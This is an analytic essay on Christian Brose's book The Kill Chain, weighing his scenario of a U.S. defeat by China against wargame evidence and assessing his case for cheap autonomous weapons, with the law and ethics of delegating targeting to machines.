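# Christian Brose's The Kill Chain and its scenario of a lost war with China

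## How does the United States lose the war in the book, and is that likely?

Christian Brose's *The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020) is about how the United States could lose a war with China, and what kind of military might prevent it. Brose wrote speeches for two secretaries of state, Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice, and became an adviser to Senator John McCain in 2009. From 2015 to 2018 he was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which McCain chaired and which oversees the Pentagon's programs and budget. The Aspen Security Forum's profile *Chris Brose* dates his move to Anduril, a weapons start-up, to 2018, so he already worked for a company with a commercial interest in the subject when the book came out.

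Brose defines a kill chain, the military term in his title, as three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting to achieve the aim. The National Interest's *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (2020) quotes his remark that the action is more often non-lethal, so jamming a radar would complete a kill chain just as sinking a ship would. Yasuhiro Sakata (坂田), a Japanese air force colonel, points out in his review of *The Kill Chain* that the Congressional Budget Office uses the term more narrowly, for the steps from identifying a target to attacking it and checking the damage. The sensors, communications, people and weapons that carry out kill chains together form a battle network. Brose believes that the side with the better battle network wins, and that Washington has instead put its money into platforms, which are large single systems such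 as aircraft carriers, fighter jets and tanks.

### The defeat, step by step

In Brose's introduction, "Playing a Losing Game", China wins largely by keeping American forces from arriving, from seeing and from talking to one another.

When the war begins, many of the ships, submarines, aircraft and munitions that the United States needs are at home, thousands of miles away, and take weeks to cross the Pacific. The Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog* quotes the passage. Cyberattacks "grind down" the movement of forces, and China attacks the cargo ships and transport planes, which cannot defend themselves, at every stage of the journey. It also attacks the satellites that supply intelligence, communications and positioning. Lasers blind some of them, jammers shut down others, and missiles shoot the rest out of orbit, leaving many American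 units "deaf, dumb, and blind".

Missiles meanwhile hit the forward bases in Japan and on Guam. In a passage quoted in PopMatters' review of *The Kill Chain*, hypersonic weapons, which fly at five times the speed of sound, destroy fighters on the ground before their pilots can take off. The carriers turn away from China to get out of range of the missiles built to sink them. That retreat makes the F-35, the main American stealth fighter, nearly useless, because it cannot fly from a safely distant deck or runway to the fighting and back without refueling in the air. The tanker aircraft that refuel it are big and easy to see on radar, and China shoots them down, so it doesn't have to find the fighters. The units already close to China are cut off, without orders or resupply.

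Missiles, jammers, lasers and computer intrusions do the damage in this scenario, and none of it requires artificial intelligence. Brose lists AI among the technologies that China is eagerly adopting, but in the book it matters mainly to his remedy, a force of cheap autonomous systems.

Brose does not say when the war takes place, what started it, what either government wants from it, or what would make one of them stop. Nuclear weapons hardly figure in the scenario, and he said at a Brookings Institution event, transcribed as *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020), that he touches on them "just very briefly" in the book. The missing political aims matter most for judging the forecast, because "losing" has no fixed meaning without them. A country can lose most of a fleet and still achieve its aim of keeping an invader off an island.

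### The briefing behind the scenario

In *The End of America's Era of Military Primacy*, an essay that the American Security Council Foundation republished in May 2020, Brose traces the scenario to a briefing that McCain had asked him to arrange on China's missiles, sensors and anti-satellite weapons. Every senator was invited, and about a dozen came. One of the briefers was David Ochmanek, a former Pentagon official who runs wargames (simulated conflicts in which people make the decisions for each side) at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Afterwards Brose and McCain spent the evening in the senator's office imagining how the war would unfold. They pictured bases in Asia as smoking holes, carriers out of the fight or sunk, satellites jammed and shot down, and perhaps thousands of Americans lost.

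That list matches the book's scenario almost item for item. The opening of *The Kill Chain* therefore looks more like two well-informed people working out what a series of games implied than like the record of a particular game.

The briefing is best dated to late 2017. Brose gives the date as "late 2017" in his own essay and "kind of 2017" at Brookings, though PopMatters puts it in 2018. McCain's health supports the earlier date. Lamothe (2017), in *McCain leaves Washington for Christmas break before contentious vote on tax bill*, reported that the senator, who had brain cancer, left for Arizona on December 17, 2017. He died the following August without returning to the Senate. The briefing was separate from Ochmanek's public testimony to the same committee on February 16, 2017, which is recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reshaping the United States Military* (2017).

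### "Almost every single time"

Brose writes that the United States has "lost almost every single time" in wargames against China over the past decade. Hammes (2021) cites the passage in his review *The Kill Chain* and adds that Brose means to shock, and that his inside knowledge makes the shock greater.

The book gives readers little to check the claim with. According to Sakata, Brose bases his view that American dominance is slipping on congressional testimony by General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on a 2017 RAND report, and on the wargames, for which he gives no details, such as how many there were, who played China, or what the American side had to do to win. Ochmanek is also the first-named author of the RAND report, so two of these three sources depend partly on the same analyst.

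Ochmanek gave his public account at a March 2019 panel, which Breaking Defense covered in *US 'Gets Its Ass Handed To It' In Wargames*. Wargamers color the American side blue and its opponent red. "In our games, when we fight Russia and China," he said, "blue gets its ass handed to it." He was describing RAND's games, which included a war with Russia in Europe as well as one with China. Defeat in these games means that blue suffers heavy losses and fails to stop red from taking its objective, such as Taiwan or the Baltic states. It does not mean that the United States is conquered.

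The details that Ochmanek and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, gave that day agree with Brose's scenario. Work said that in every case he knew of, the F-35 dominates in the air but is destroyed in large numbers on the ground. In their account, supply bases burn, so many missiles arrive at once that the defending batteries cannot cope, and American communications end up, in Ochmanek's words, "suppressed, if not shattered". Work added that when the team playing the enemy in a live exercise really destroys the command network, "we stop the exercise", because otherwise nobody else gets any training. American forces have therefore had little practice fighting under the conditions Brose expects.

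Ochmanek also thought the worst of it could be fixed for about $24 billion a year. This was a rough estimate. The Air Force had asked RAND for a plan, and RAND's analysts could not find a way to spend more than $8 billion a year on it, so Ochmanek tripled that figure to cover the Army and the Navy. The money, a little over 3 percent of the $750 billion defense budget then about to go to Congress, would buy long-range missiles, missile defenses and jam-resistant communications, all already in production. If the military can fix its worst failings for that share of its budget, its position is less desperate than the phrase "almost every single time" suggests, though nobody has shown in public that the fixes would turn the losses into wins.

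The finding is old. Sakata retells the book's account of a series of war games that began in 1999 under Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. The games imagined a war in about 2025 to 2030 against an unnamed opponent of equal strength, whom the players took to be China. By 2001, the results showed such an opponent quickly finding American forces and destroying them with precise long-range weapons. After the attacks of September 11, the Pentagon turned to other wars.

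### A game the United States wins

The best-known public war games ended differently. In January 2023, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The First Battle of the Next War*, which reports the results of playing out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most runs the invasion failed and Taiwan stayed self-governing, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships, typically including two US aircraft carriers, along with hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members.

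Goldstein (2025), in *Target Taiwan*, a study for the think tank Defense Priorities, describes episodes from the CSIS report that resemble Brose's introduction. In one run, the American side tried to fly an Army brigade onto Taiwan, and China destroyed two of its three battalions, roughly 2,000 soldiers, in the air. In another, China shot down escorted transport planes that were trying to resupply Marines, and nobody tried again. The ships that carry equipment for large ground units could not get through.

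The CSIS games support much of Brose's description of the war but contradict his outcome. China stops reinforcements and destroys expensive platforms, but in most runs it still fails to take Taiwan.

Later evidence from inside the government supports Brose, but outsiders cannot examine it. In December 2025 the editorial board of the *New York Times* described a classified assessment called the "Overmatch" brief, which the Office of Net Assessment had prepared and senior White House officials had received over several years. According to Asia Times's summary of the editorial, the brief describes China destroying American aircraft, large ships and satellites early in a war over Taiwan, and officials told the *New York Times* that Pentagon wargames consistently end in defeat. In a podcast interview in November 2024, before he became defense secretary, Pete Hegseth said that in the Pentagon's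 games against China "we lose every time." He held no Pentagon post then, and his remark is better read as a sign of how widely the claim had spread than as a new report of results.

### Why the games disagree

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as winning. Ochmanek counts a war game as a U.S. loss when the adversary achieves its objective. CSIS applies the same test and finds that China usually fails, though the United States suffers losses that many Americans would call a disaster. The test can't be applied to Brose's scenario because he doesn't say what China is trying to achieve, and the opening days he describes are consistent with either outcome.

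The rest comes from the designers' assumptions. CSIS found that a successful defense depended on Taiwan's own troops holding out and on the United States being free to fight from its bases in Japan. Without those bases, the odds favor China. Goldstein is unusually open about his assumptions. He grants the United States access to allied bases, but he also assumes that Taiwan's forces contribute little, that China achieves some surprise, that Beijing will accept enormous losses, and that it will carry infantry across in civilian ships, which gives American submarines far more targets than they can sink. He concludes that the defense could well fail. An important difference from Brose's book, where missiles catch the aircraft on the ground, is that Goldstein thinks China would probably not strike American bases before the United States joins the war, since a strike would bring it in.

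A game that covers only the first weeks of a war will also tend to understate the importance of munitions, because a side can use its last missiles to win the first month and the scoring may not reflect that it has run out. The Asia Times article cites Seth Jones and Alexander Palmer of CSIS, who wrote in 2024 that China was producing weapons in key areas five to six times as fast as the United States.

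The likelihood of defeat also depends on how well China's weapons would work. To hit a carrier hundreds of miles out to sea, China has to find it, track it as it moves, and send corrections to a missile in flight. This long kill chain can break at many points. A designer has to assume how often it breaks, and the evidence has been moving in China's favor. In *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, Trevithick (2026) reports on remarks by Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, at a defense forum in December 2026. Rounds said China is building AI into its own version of the American Joint Fires Network, which links sensors to weapons, and that in the past year this had happened "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". AI can sort the flood of sensor data, flag likely targets and help match a weapon to each. If Rounds is right,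 AI now contributes to the defeat, which did not depend on it in 2020.

His remarks include no test results. Brad Bowman, another analyst whom Asia Times cites, suspects that China may be unveiling a series of new weapons partly so that American intelligence cannot tell hype from real capability. A wargame designer who takes every unveiling at face value will make the Chinese side too strong.

### Why a lost game is not a forecast

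Even if Brose is exactly right that the United States lost nearly every game for ten years, it does not follow that it would probably lose the war. Each game shows what happened when certain people played from a certain starting point under certain rules. Turning these results into a probability would require knowing how likely each starting point is and how closely the rules match real weapons and commanders, and nobody knows either. Repeating a game does not help much, since every run uses the same assumptions. The results of the 24 CSIS runs therefore cannot be read as odds either.

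Planners also choose hard cases on purpose. Brose told the Brookings audience that the country should build toward the "most stressing case" it might face. That is sensible planning, but it guarantees a high rate of failure. Those failures help planners find weaknesses, but they don't measure the likelihood of defeat, just as crash tests don't measure a driver's chance of dying on the way to work.

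The likelihood of a war is a separate question. Work, who accepted the bleak results, said in 2019 that he did not think China or Russia was eager to try anything soon. He worried more about the period 10 to 20 years ahead, roughly 2029 to 2039.

War game designers with different methods and different conclusions keep finding that runways, large surface ships, supply lines and communications fail early against China. That part of Brose's scenario is likely if the war he describes takes place, but total defeat is one of several possible endings.

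### Are the games a sales pitch?

Soon after Ochmanek's remarks, a naval commentator complained in USNI Blog's *Wargames as Sales Tool?* that people should use wargames to test plans, not to sell them. He recalled earlier games that had "proved" the case for a fully networked fleet, while people who warned about jamming were told their thinking was out of date. Now the games had produced a new result, along with a price, and he asked where that result had been five or ten years earlier.

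The suspicion has some basis. Ochmanek gave his $24 billion figure a week before the Pentagon released its budget request. Brose has said the briefing for senators took place amid fights over military spending, and that he and McCain wanted it to show their colleagues the stakes, in order to steady the budget and begin the shift to a different kind of force. He then joined a company that builds for that force, as he disclosed in the essay.

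The people who publicize the games have a fair answer. At Brookings, Brose argued that a country that does not agree it has a problem will not agree on a solution, and that most of Congress had no idea what Pentagon specialists took for granted. The briefing also came before he joined Anduril, which supports his case. As for where the result was ten years earlier, Marshall's games had produced it by 2001, and the blogger himself writes that insiders had known about the weaknesses for decades. He objects to those who kept quiet about them. People who are not arguing for more weapons also cite the weaknesses. Goldstein describes the same vulnerable airfields and ships to argue that the United States should not draw a red line at Taiwan, and he says that more spending on deployments cannot overcome China's advantages of distance and will.

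The complaint is stronger against using the games to decide what to buy. Ochmanek responded to the losses by asking for more missiles, better defenses and tougher radios, most of which the existing force could use, while Brose asked for a different force. Someone would have to replay the games with the force Brose wants to find out which of them is right, because a game in which today's military loses can't show that.

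## What force does Brose want instead, and would it work?

Those games would have to test a force that is nearly the opposite of today's. Brose wants very large numbers of small, mostly autonomous machines that share what they detect over a network and are cheap enough for a commander to lose by the hundred. They would gradually take over work from the few large, crewed platforms that the United States relies on now. He had described the same force in 2019, a year before the book, in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that *Majalla* later reprinted.

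### Buying wins instead of players

If, as Brose believes, the side with the faster and more reliable kill chain wins, then a ship or aircraft matters only for what it adds to that chain. But the Pentagon buys weapons by type, replacing a fighter with a better fighter and a carrier with a better carrier. In *Reimagining Defense Strategy*, Bradford (2021) reports that Brose compared this to baseball teams that for a century paid for batting averages and home runs when they needed to buy wins.

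The old way of buying weapons worked while American forces could hide, get close to an enemy and fly from bases safe from attack. An opponent with good sensors and long-range missiles has only a few targets to hit if those forces rely on a few costly platforms. Thousands of cheap platforms would give it far more targets, hardly any of them worth a missile, but they have to be spread out. According to a Hoover Institution article, the historian Martin van Creveld argued more than two decades ago that massed forces just give precise weapons more to hit.

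In 2019 Brose wrote that the United States "will win over time" if its opponents need more time and money to destroy American systems than it needs to replace them. That depends on the price of those systems. In *Moneyball Military*, an essay for Hoover, Brose (2023) compares an Air Force cruise missile, the JASSM-ER, with an electric car. The Air Force was buying 525 missiles a year at about $1.35 million each, while one Tesla factory turned out 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at an average of $37,000. He doubts that the missile is the more complicated product. But cars sell by the million and don't have to find a warship through jamming, so the comparison is better evidence of how volume affects prices than of what a missile should cost. Hammes notes Brose's own warning that so many cheap systems add up to a large bill.

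### What AI does at each step

AI's first job would be to sort the data that military machines collect. In a passage of the book quoted in Isegoria's *The information that most US military machines collect is not actually processed* (2022), Brose explains that most American machines store their data until they return, or stream all of it back to an operations center. Tens of thousands of people then comb through it. Software on board could pick out the few seconds that show a missile launcher and send only those, so much less data would have to get through a jammed radio link. AI already does some of this sorting at headquarters. Newcastle University (2026) cites a 2024 Georgetown University investigation which found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used AI to cut an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to 20.

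At the second step, AI can compare the available weapons with the targets and offer a commander options based on which drones are near enough, have fuel left and are least needed elsewhere. At the third, it keeps a vehicle on course, routes it around defenses and, in an autonomous weapon, finds and attacks the target.

The larger change is in how many machines one person can direct. Brose told Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in an interview published as *Transcript* (2020), that today's unmanned systems are "actually pretty exquisitely manned". A Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, has nobody aboard but needs many people on the ground to make it useful. Brose wants to invert the ratio, so that one person sets the task and its limits for many machines. That person would trust the machines only after testing and training like those human subordinates go through.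 Deciding how much killing to delegate to them is harder than deciding how much sorting to delegate.

Brose thinks the war he expects makes autonomy necessary. A drone steered by radio is little use once the enemy jams the link, and a network that runs through one headquarters fails when the headquarters does. He wants a mesh network, in which each machine passes messages by whatever route is still open and keeps working alone if there is none. Autonomy is also necessary because a military that expects to lose machines by the thousand can't give each one a crew or a remote pilot.

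Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) lists fiber-optic guidance, alongside onboard AI targeting, as a way to make mass-produced drones immune to jamming. The operator controls the drone through a cable that it trails behind it. This works over the short distances of a land front but not over those of the western Pacific, so Brose's argument holds for the war he has in mind.

### The arithmetic of a kill chain

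An example with invented numbers shows why Brose cares more about the chain than about any one weapon. Suppose American forces find and recognize an enemy ship 80 percent of the time, make a decision and get the order through 80 percent of the time, and hit 80 percent of the time when they fire. All three steps have to succeed, so the chain works 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Raising any one step to 95 percent brings the total to 61 percent.

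Speed matters because targets move. If an hour passes between the sighting and the missile's arrival, a ship doing 30 knots may be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of where it was seen, a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles. If ten minutes pass, the circle is less than 80 square nautical miles. Suppose the missile can search 8 nautical miles around the point it was aimed at, and the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. A missile that arrives after ten minutes will always have the ship in view, while one that arrives after an hour will have it in view about 7 percent of the time.

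If ten cheap missiles replace the one good one, each with only a 30 percent chance of getting through and hitting, the chance that all ten fail is about 3 percent, so the last step now succeeds 97 percent of the time. But the whole chain succeeds only 62 percent of the time, and perfect shooting could not raise that past 64 percent, because finding and deciding together still fail more than a third of the time. This illustrates Brose's expectation, in Bradford's account, that technology will matter more before the shot than in the shot itself. *The Realities of 21st Century Defense Contracting* (Vernon 2022) takes the opposite view: "Atoms are more important than bits when killing people." On this arithmetic, money is best spent on the weakest link, which will differ from one war to another.

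The calculation for ten missiles also assumes that they fail independently. But cheap machines of one design share radios, navigation and software, so having more of them protects much less against an enemy who has found a common flaw than against random failures. If there is a 40 percent chance that jamming defeats the whole batch, the last step's chance of success drops to 58 percent, which is worse than with the single good missile, and the whole chain's chance drops to 37 percent.

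### Defense without dominance

Brose would use this force for a more modest purpose than American planners are used to. He calls it defense without dominance, and the Washington Examiner quotes him defining the goal as "preventing China from achieving a position of military dominance in Asia." The United States would turn anti-access/area denial against China, using missiles, sensors and drones to keep Chinese forces out of the sea and air they would have to cross. It would not try to regain control of those areas itself. This is easier because an invader of Taiwan has to cross the strait and hold the island, while the defenders only have to stop it.

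The main change between the essay and the book is Brose's aim. In 2019 he still told planners to buy networks that could achieve "air superiority or control of the seas", and he predicted that militaries that adapted would dominate those that did not. By 2020 he asked only that neither side dominate. When a panelist at Brookings asked whether the loss of conventional superiority should mean relying more on nuclear weapons, Brose said he did not want to live in such a world, because every dispute would then have to go to the brink of nuclear war.

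Mitchell White, a former Army officer, doubts that the idea is coherent. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, he says Brose makes a straw man of the existing force, a few high-technology platforms sent over long distances, so that he can offer Silicon Valley's methods as the cure. He also says Brose neglects the oceans, and he is right. Brose wants large numbers of autonomous systems, missiles and jammers in Europe and Asia before a war starts, and eventually factories there too. Somebody has to ship and defend all this, which looks a good deal like the expeditionary warfare Brose wants to leave behind. White also complains that the book doesn't deal with cyber security, a serious omission for a force whose machines would share software.

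The straw man charge is less convincing, because Brose does not propose to scrap the old force. He told the Brookings audience that the country would probably need aircraft carriers for many years, that an old bomber used in a new way might sometimes be the best answer, and that he would like to see how trading "a carrier or two" for ground-based missiles worked out. He also conceded to Clark that the best network might consist entirely of old systems. He is less careful in writing. In his 2019 essay he said without qualification that a military of a few large, crewed systems "will not survive on future battlefields", so it is understandable that reviewers took him literally.

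David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the Washington Examiner that there is "no silver bullet solution" and that the book addresses only part of a complex problem, but that swarms of uncrewed vehicles certainly belong in the future force. Brose's position is close to this, since he admitted at Brookings that he did not know what the right answers were.

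### Five percent and a yearly contest

To move from the current force to the one he wants, Brose would have senior leaders set aside about 5 percent of the defense budget at the start of each year, which Hammes puts at almost $40 billion, and name specific problems to solve. One of his examples is keeping forward bases from becoming "smoking holes in the ground 48 hours into the start of the conflict". Start-ups, established contractors, government laboratories and the services would compete. The best solution would get money to expand, and the losers could try again the next year. He accepts that this will not work for something as large as an aircraft carrier.

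Wong (2020), in *Book Review*, gives an example that supports this approach. Between 1996 and 2011 the military spent $6 billion on a new tactical radio, then canceled the program before it produced a single one. Harris, a company that had lost the contract, spent $200 million of its own on a less ambitious radio, which succeeded in 2008 and became the standard for the Army and the Marine Corps. This is only one case, but a yearly contest would reward this sort of result.

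Moving the money is harder. The Pentagon may shift only about half a percent of its budget in a given year, according to a passage from the book posted on Isegoria, and often needs four congressional committees to agree. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, told Brose at Brookings that she had thought it a huge win when the department moved perhaps 2 percent in this direction near the end of the Obama administration. Brose agreed that change on this scale needs strong civilian leaders, but said "you will always lose every fight that you never chose to take on". He cited the plan to buy new JSTARS radar aircraft, which Congress and the Pentagon stopped together even though many people thought Congress would never give it up.

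According to American University's *Book Review*, Brose suggests talking to key members of Congress early and frankly about what existing platforms can't do, getting industry to lobby for the new systems, and promising to base them in the same states and districts as the old ones. He would also bring back earmarks, spending that individual members request, if the requests were public. These tactics use the incentives that members already have. Hammes goes too far in objecting that Brose has no suggestions for changing the incentives that lead Congress to support old systems, and that no solution can succeed without such suggestions. But it is unclear whether Brose's tactics would be enough to retire a carrier.

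In 2020 Brose expected the Pentagon to have to make the transition with less money, but by 2023 he was asking for tens of billions of dollars on top of its existing budget. Money is now less scarce. The Cipher Brief's *A Bridge Too Small* reports a request of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, and 5 percent of that would be $75 billion.

Other critics think the book neglects what a military needs besides new machines to win wars. Hammes says it omits strategy, resources, training and operational concepts (worked-out ideas of how forces will fight). Daniel Sukman, an Army strategist who reviewed the book in *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2021, calls buying new platforms without a tested concept a fool's errand. He cites the Army's Future Combat Systems, a failed attempt at a networked family of vehicles, as a warning about haste. Brose's contests would do some of this testing, since they judge a system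 by whether it solves a real problem, but they would not teach a commander how to fight with ten thousand drones. Karlin complained that Brose neglected people, and Brose conceded the point. He said he had left the subject out because it needed its own book, though he thought it central and wanted people to be able to leave the military and return without penalty.

### What Ukraine tests

Scholars were skeptical about drones and AI before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave them a much larger case to study. Antonio Calcara and colleagues, in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), examined Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming and need other forces to support them. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgment more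 valuable and therefore better targets. An enemy could disrupt Brose's kill chain by feeding false data into its first step, without shooting anything down.

The war in Ukraine supports Brose's argument most strongly on the need for quantity. Ferguson (2025) cites a British estimate from 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, a stockpile of a few thousand would last days or weeks. Ukraine's president then set out to produce a million drones in 2024. Expensive munitions ran short too. According to Brose's 2023 essay, Ukrainian forces used up a decade's production of antitank and antiaircraft weapons in the first several months of the war, and new supplies were two and a half years away.

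Autonomy has been tested less. It Can Think's *Automating the Kill Chain* describes Ukrainian drones that lock on to an assigned target and pursue it by themselves. This gets a drone through the last, most heavily jammed stretch of its flight, but one person directing a swarm would require far more autonomy.

In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson draws a lesson nearly opposite to Brose's. He warns that replacing soldiers with machines may endanger civilians and make wars harder to stop, and that the "cheap and easy way" can leave a situation on the ground that only large numbers of infantry can control. The warning partly applies to Taiwan. Drones may sink much of an invasion fleet, but Taiwanese troops would still have to hold out against whatever forces got ashore, as they had to in the CSIS games.

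Brose's claims about Ukraine are narrower than his reputation suggests. In 2023 he wrote that it was risky to draw clear conclusions while the fighting continued, that tanks and aircraft were not obsolete, and that new technology arrives through an interplay of old and new weapons. *America Must Prepare to Face the Foes of the Future* (Brose, 2025) was bolder. It appeared weeks after Ukraine struck Russian air bases with drones and Israel attacked Iran from within using drone parts it had smuggled in. In both cases cheap machines damaged hardware worth many times more. But both attackers had first secretly moved their drones close to the target, which an American commander could not count on doing in China.

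### What Epic Fury tests

Operation Epic Fury, the American war with Iran that began in 2026, tested the other side of the argument, because this time the United States had most of the expensive weapons. *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) quotes Brose in June 2026 as saying that American forces had fired "eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks". The Tomahawk is the Navy's long-range cruise missile. Brose, by then Anduril's president, was promoting a factory that makes cheaper munitions. He gave neither the number of missiles fired nor the yearly output he was dividing by, so his figure is an interested party's estimate. A figure in years is also higher when the Pentagon has been buying few missiles, so it reflects low production as much as heavy firing. Either way, it supports his case for cheaper missiles, though he said the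 government should not stop buying the expensive ones.

The same war complicates Brose's central claim. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces, said AI tools had cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, Newcastle University reports. The United States therefore had a fast kill chain and, with Israel, did what Brose called "an enormous amount of damage". Yet Brose said Iran was "still in the fight", and credited its cheap drones and similar weapons. If so, the side with the better battle network can win most engagements and still fail to get the result it wants from the war. Iran's resilience does support the other half of his argument, that large numbers of cheap weapons are hard to exhaust.

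### The Pacific problem

Neither war involved moving a force across an ocean while a major power attacked it. *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025) describes the difficulty with China as distance combined with long-range sensors and missiles. Many of the most important drones in Ukraine fly a short way from a trench or a truck. A drone that carries a useful warhead hundreds of miles over water needs more fuel, a bigger body and better navigation, all of which raise its price. Brose himself puts longer-range missiles and autonomous fighter aircraft at the high end of his cheap systems.

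Brose wants to put the machines in place early and give many of them to allies, including Taiwan. But in his scenario, the forward bases are among the first things China hits. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* suggests building missiles and drones into standard shipping containers, which look like any other cargo until they fire. These hidden launchers could survive the opening attack, but they would still need target data and, in a long war, more missiles.

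Production is another worry, because Ukraine and Iran were not fighting the world's largest manufacturer. In a 2023 essay, Brose repeats a reported Navy estimate that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, and adds that China is investing heavily in robotics, batteries and microelectronics, all of which go into cheap drones. China might well produce more expendable systems than the United States, and the American side would then have to rely on needing fewer of them to stop an invasion than China needs to carry one out.

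Clark has come closest to trying such a force in a game. He told Brose that players in his wargames liked to use swarms of cheap machines to keep an enemy's defenses busy while a few better systems went after its command posts and long-range sensors. He did not say how often those players won. He thinks it makes a big difference if even a tenth of the force is uncrewed or autonomous. Clark advocated the idea, and Brose had borrowed from his work for the book.

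## Is it safe to give machines more of the kill chain?

Brose also adapted the title of his chapter on autonomous weapons, "Human Command, Machine Control", from a phrase that Clark coined with a colleague, Dan Patt. The Pentagon usually speaks of "manned/unmanned teaming", a term Brose told Clark he dislikes because it puts the person and the machine on an equal footing, whereas he treats the machine as a subordinate. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, but Brose thinks the commander has only delegated a task to it, as he might to a junior officer, and is still responsible for the result.

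American University's reviewer notes that Brose calls the use of such weapons "neither expected nor wanted". He still defends them because he thinks the force he proposes can't fight through jamming without them.

### Better than a person under stress

As Hammes summarizes Brose's standard, an autonomous weapon does not have to decide perfectly, only better than people decide under the stress of combat.

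People make bad decisions often enough that this is a serious argument. In July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, while the ship's combat system showed it climbing. Heller (2023), a legal scholar who writes about autonomous weapons in general and not about Brose, argues that nearly every critic compares the machine with an idealized soldier who sees the world accurately and understands it rationally.

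Brose would have commanders set clear limits on each task and trust the machines only as far as their testing and training justify. He told Clark that existing law, policy and procedure would carry over. These limits would have to be more explicit than orders to a person. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* reports that David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and a co-author list some of them: geographic boundaries, time limits, criteria for targets, conditions for aborting, and instructions for when communications fail.

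Finding out whether a weapon meets the standard is hard. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The results also hold only for conditions like those of the trials. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident wrong answers in another, and that enemies will create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* makes the more basic objection that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability with a person's, because a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where. A military could make a partial comparison by putting crews and machines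 through the same exercises, but no exercise reproduces a war with China.

Comparing error rates also leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose human crews pick the wrong target in 2 percent of their attacks and machines do so in 1 percent. Crews who make 1,000 attacks will hit 20 wrong targets. If cheap machines make 10,000 attacks possible, they will hit 100. The machines would meet Brose's standard but hit five times as many wrong targets. Brose could reply that the extra attacks might end the war sooner, but that is a different defense from saying that machines make fewer mistakes.

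The book's reviewers were mostly military officers and defense scholars, and few writers on arms control or AI risk seem to have reviewed it. Martin Cook, a specialist in military ethics who reviewed it for the *Naval War College Review* in 2020, raised no objection to autonomous weapons. White complained in *The Strategy Bridge* that Brose spends only a few paragraphs on the ethics of remote warfare, and uses them to present such warfare as more ethical than the current approach. Most of the objections below therefore come from people who were writing about autonomous weapons or American war plans in general, rather than responding to Brose.

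### Law and responsibility

The laws of war require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. A human rights expert quoted by Common Dreams wants American safeguards to cover both duties. The second duty is harder to automate because the value of destroying a target changes as the battle unfolds.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) calls for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a narrower position since 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on what they can target and on where and how long they can operate,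 and it wants a person to be able to intervene and switch them off.

Brose could accept a good deal of the Red Cross's position. His machines would mostly hunt ships, aircraft and missile launchers, and much of the fighting would take place at sea, away from civilians. But the rules would still matter in his war. Goldstein expects China to carry infantry to Taiwan in civilian ships, and a drone that recognizes a ferry by its shape can't detect whether it holds soldiers or passengers. A commander could limit the drones to attacking ships that approach the landing beaches after a certain hour, but would have to make that judgment before anyone had seen the ship. Brose would find it harder to meet the demand that a person be able to switch the weapon off, since he wants machines that keep working after jamming has cut their communications.

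Brose could answer the question of responsibility as Kendall (2026) does in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*. Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, sees no need for a ban and would hold people who use indiscriminate weapons accountable under the existing law of armed conflict. He concedes that lawyers would have to work out who in the chain of control is liable and by what standard. A pending U.S. Senate bill starts to address this by defining a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon.

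A law can name the officer without ensuring that he really made a decision. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, warns that AI can become "a kind of moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorized rather than as their own act. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects supervisors working at machine speed to become rubber stamps. Something like this happened in 2003, when an American Patriot battery's software in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

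In a monograph for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define what human judgment means throughout an engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This suits the force Brose proposes better than a rule about supervision, because if nobody can reach the drones after launch, people can control them only beforehand, by choosing the target, area and time.

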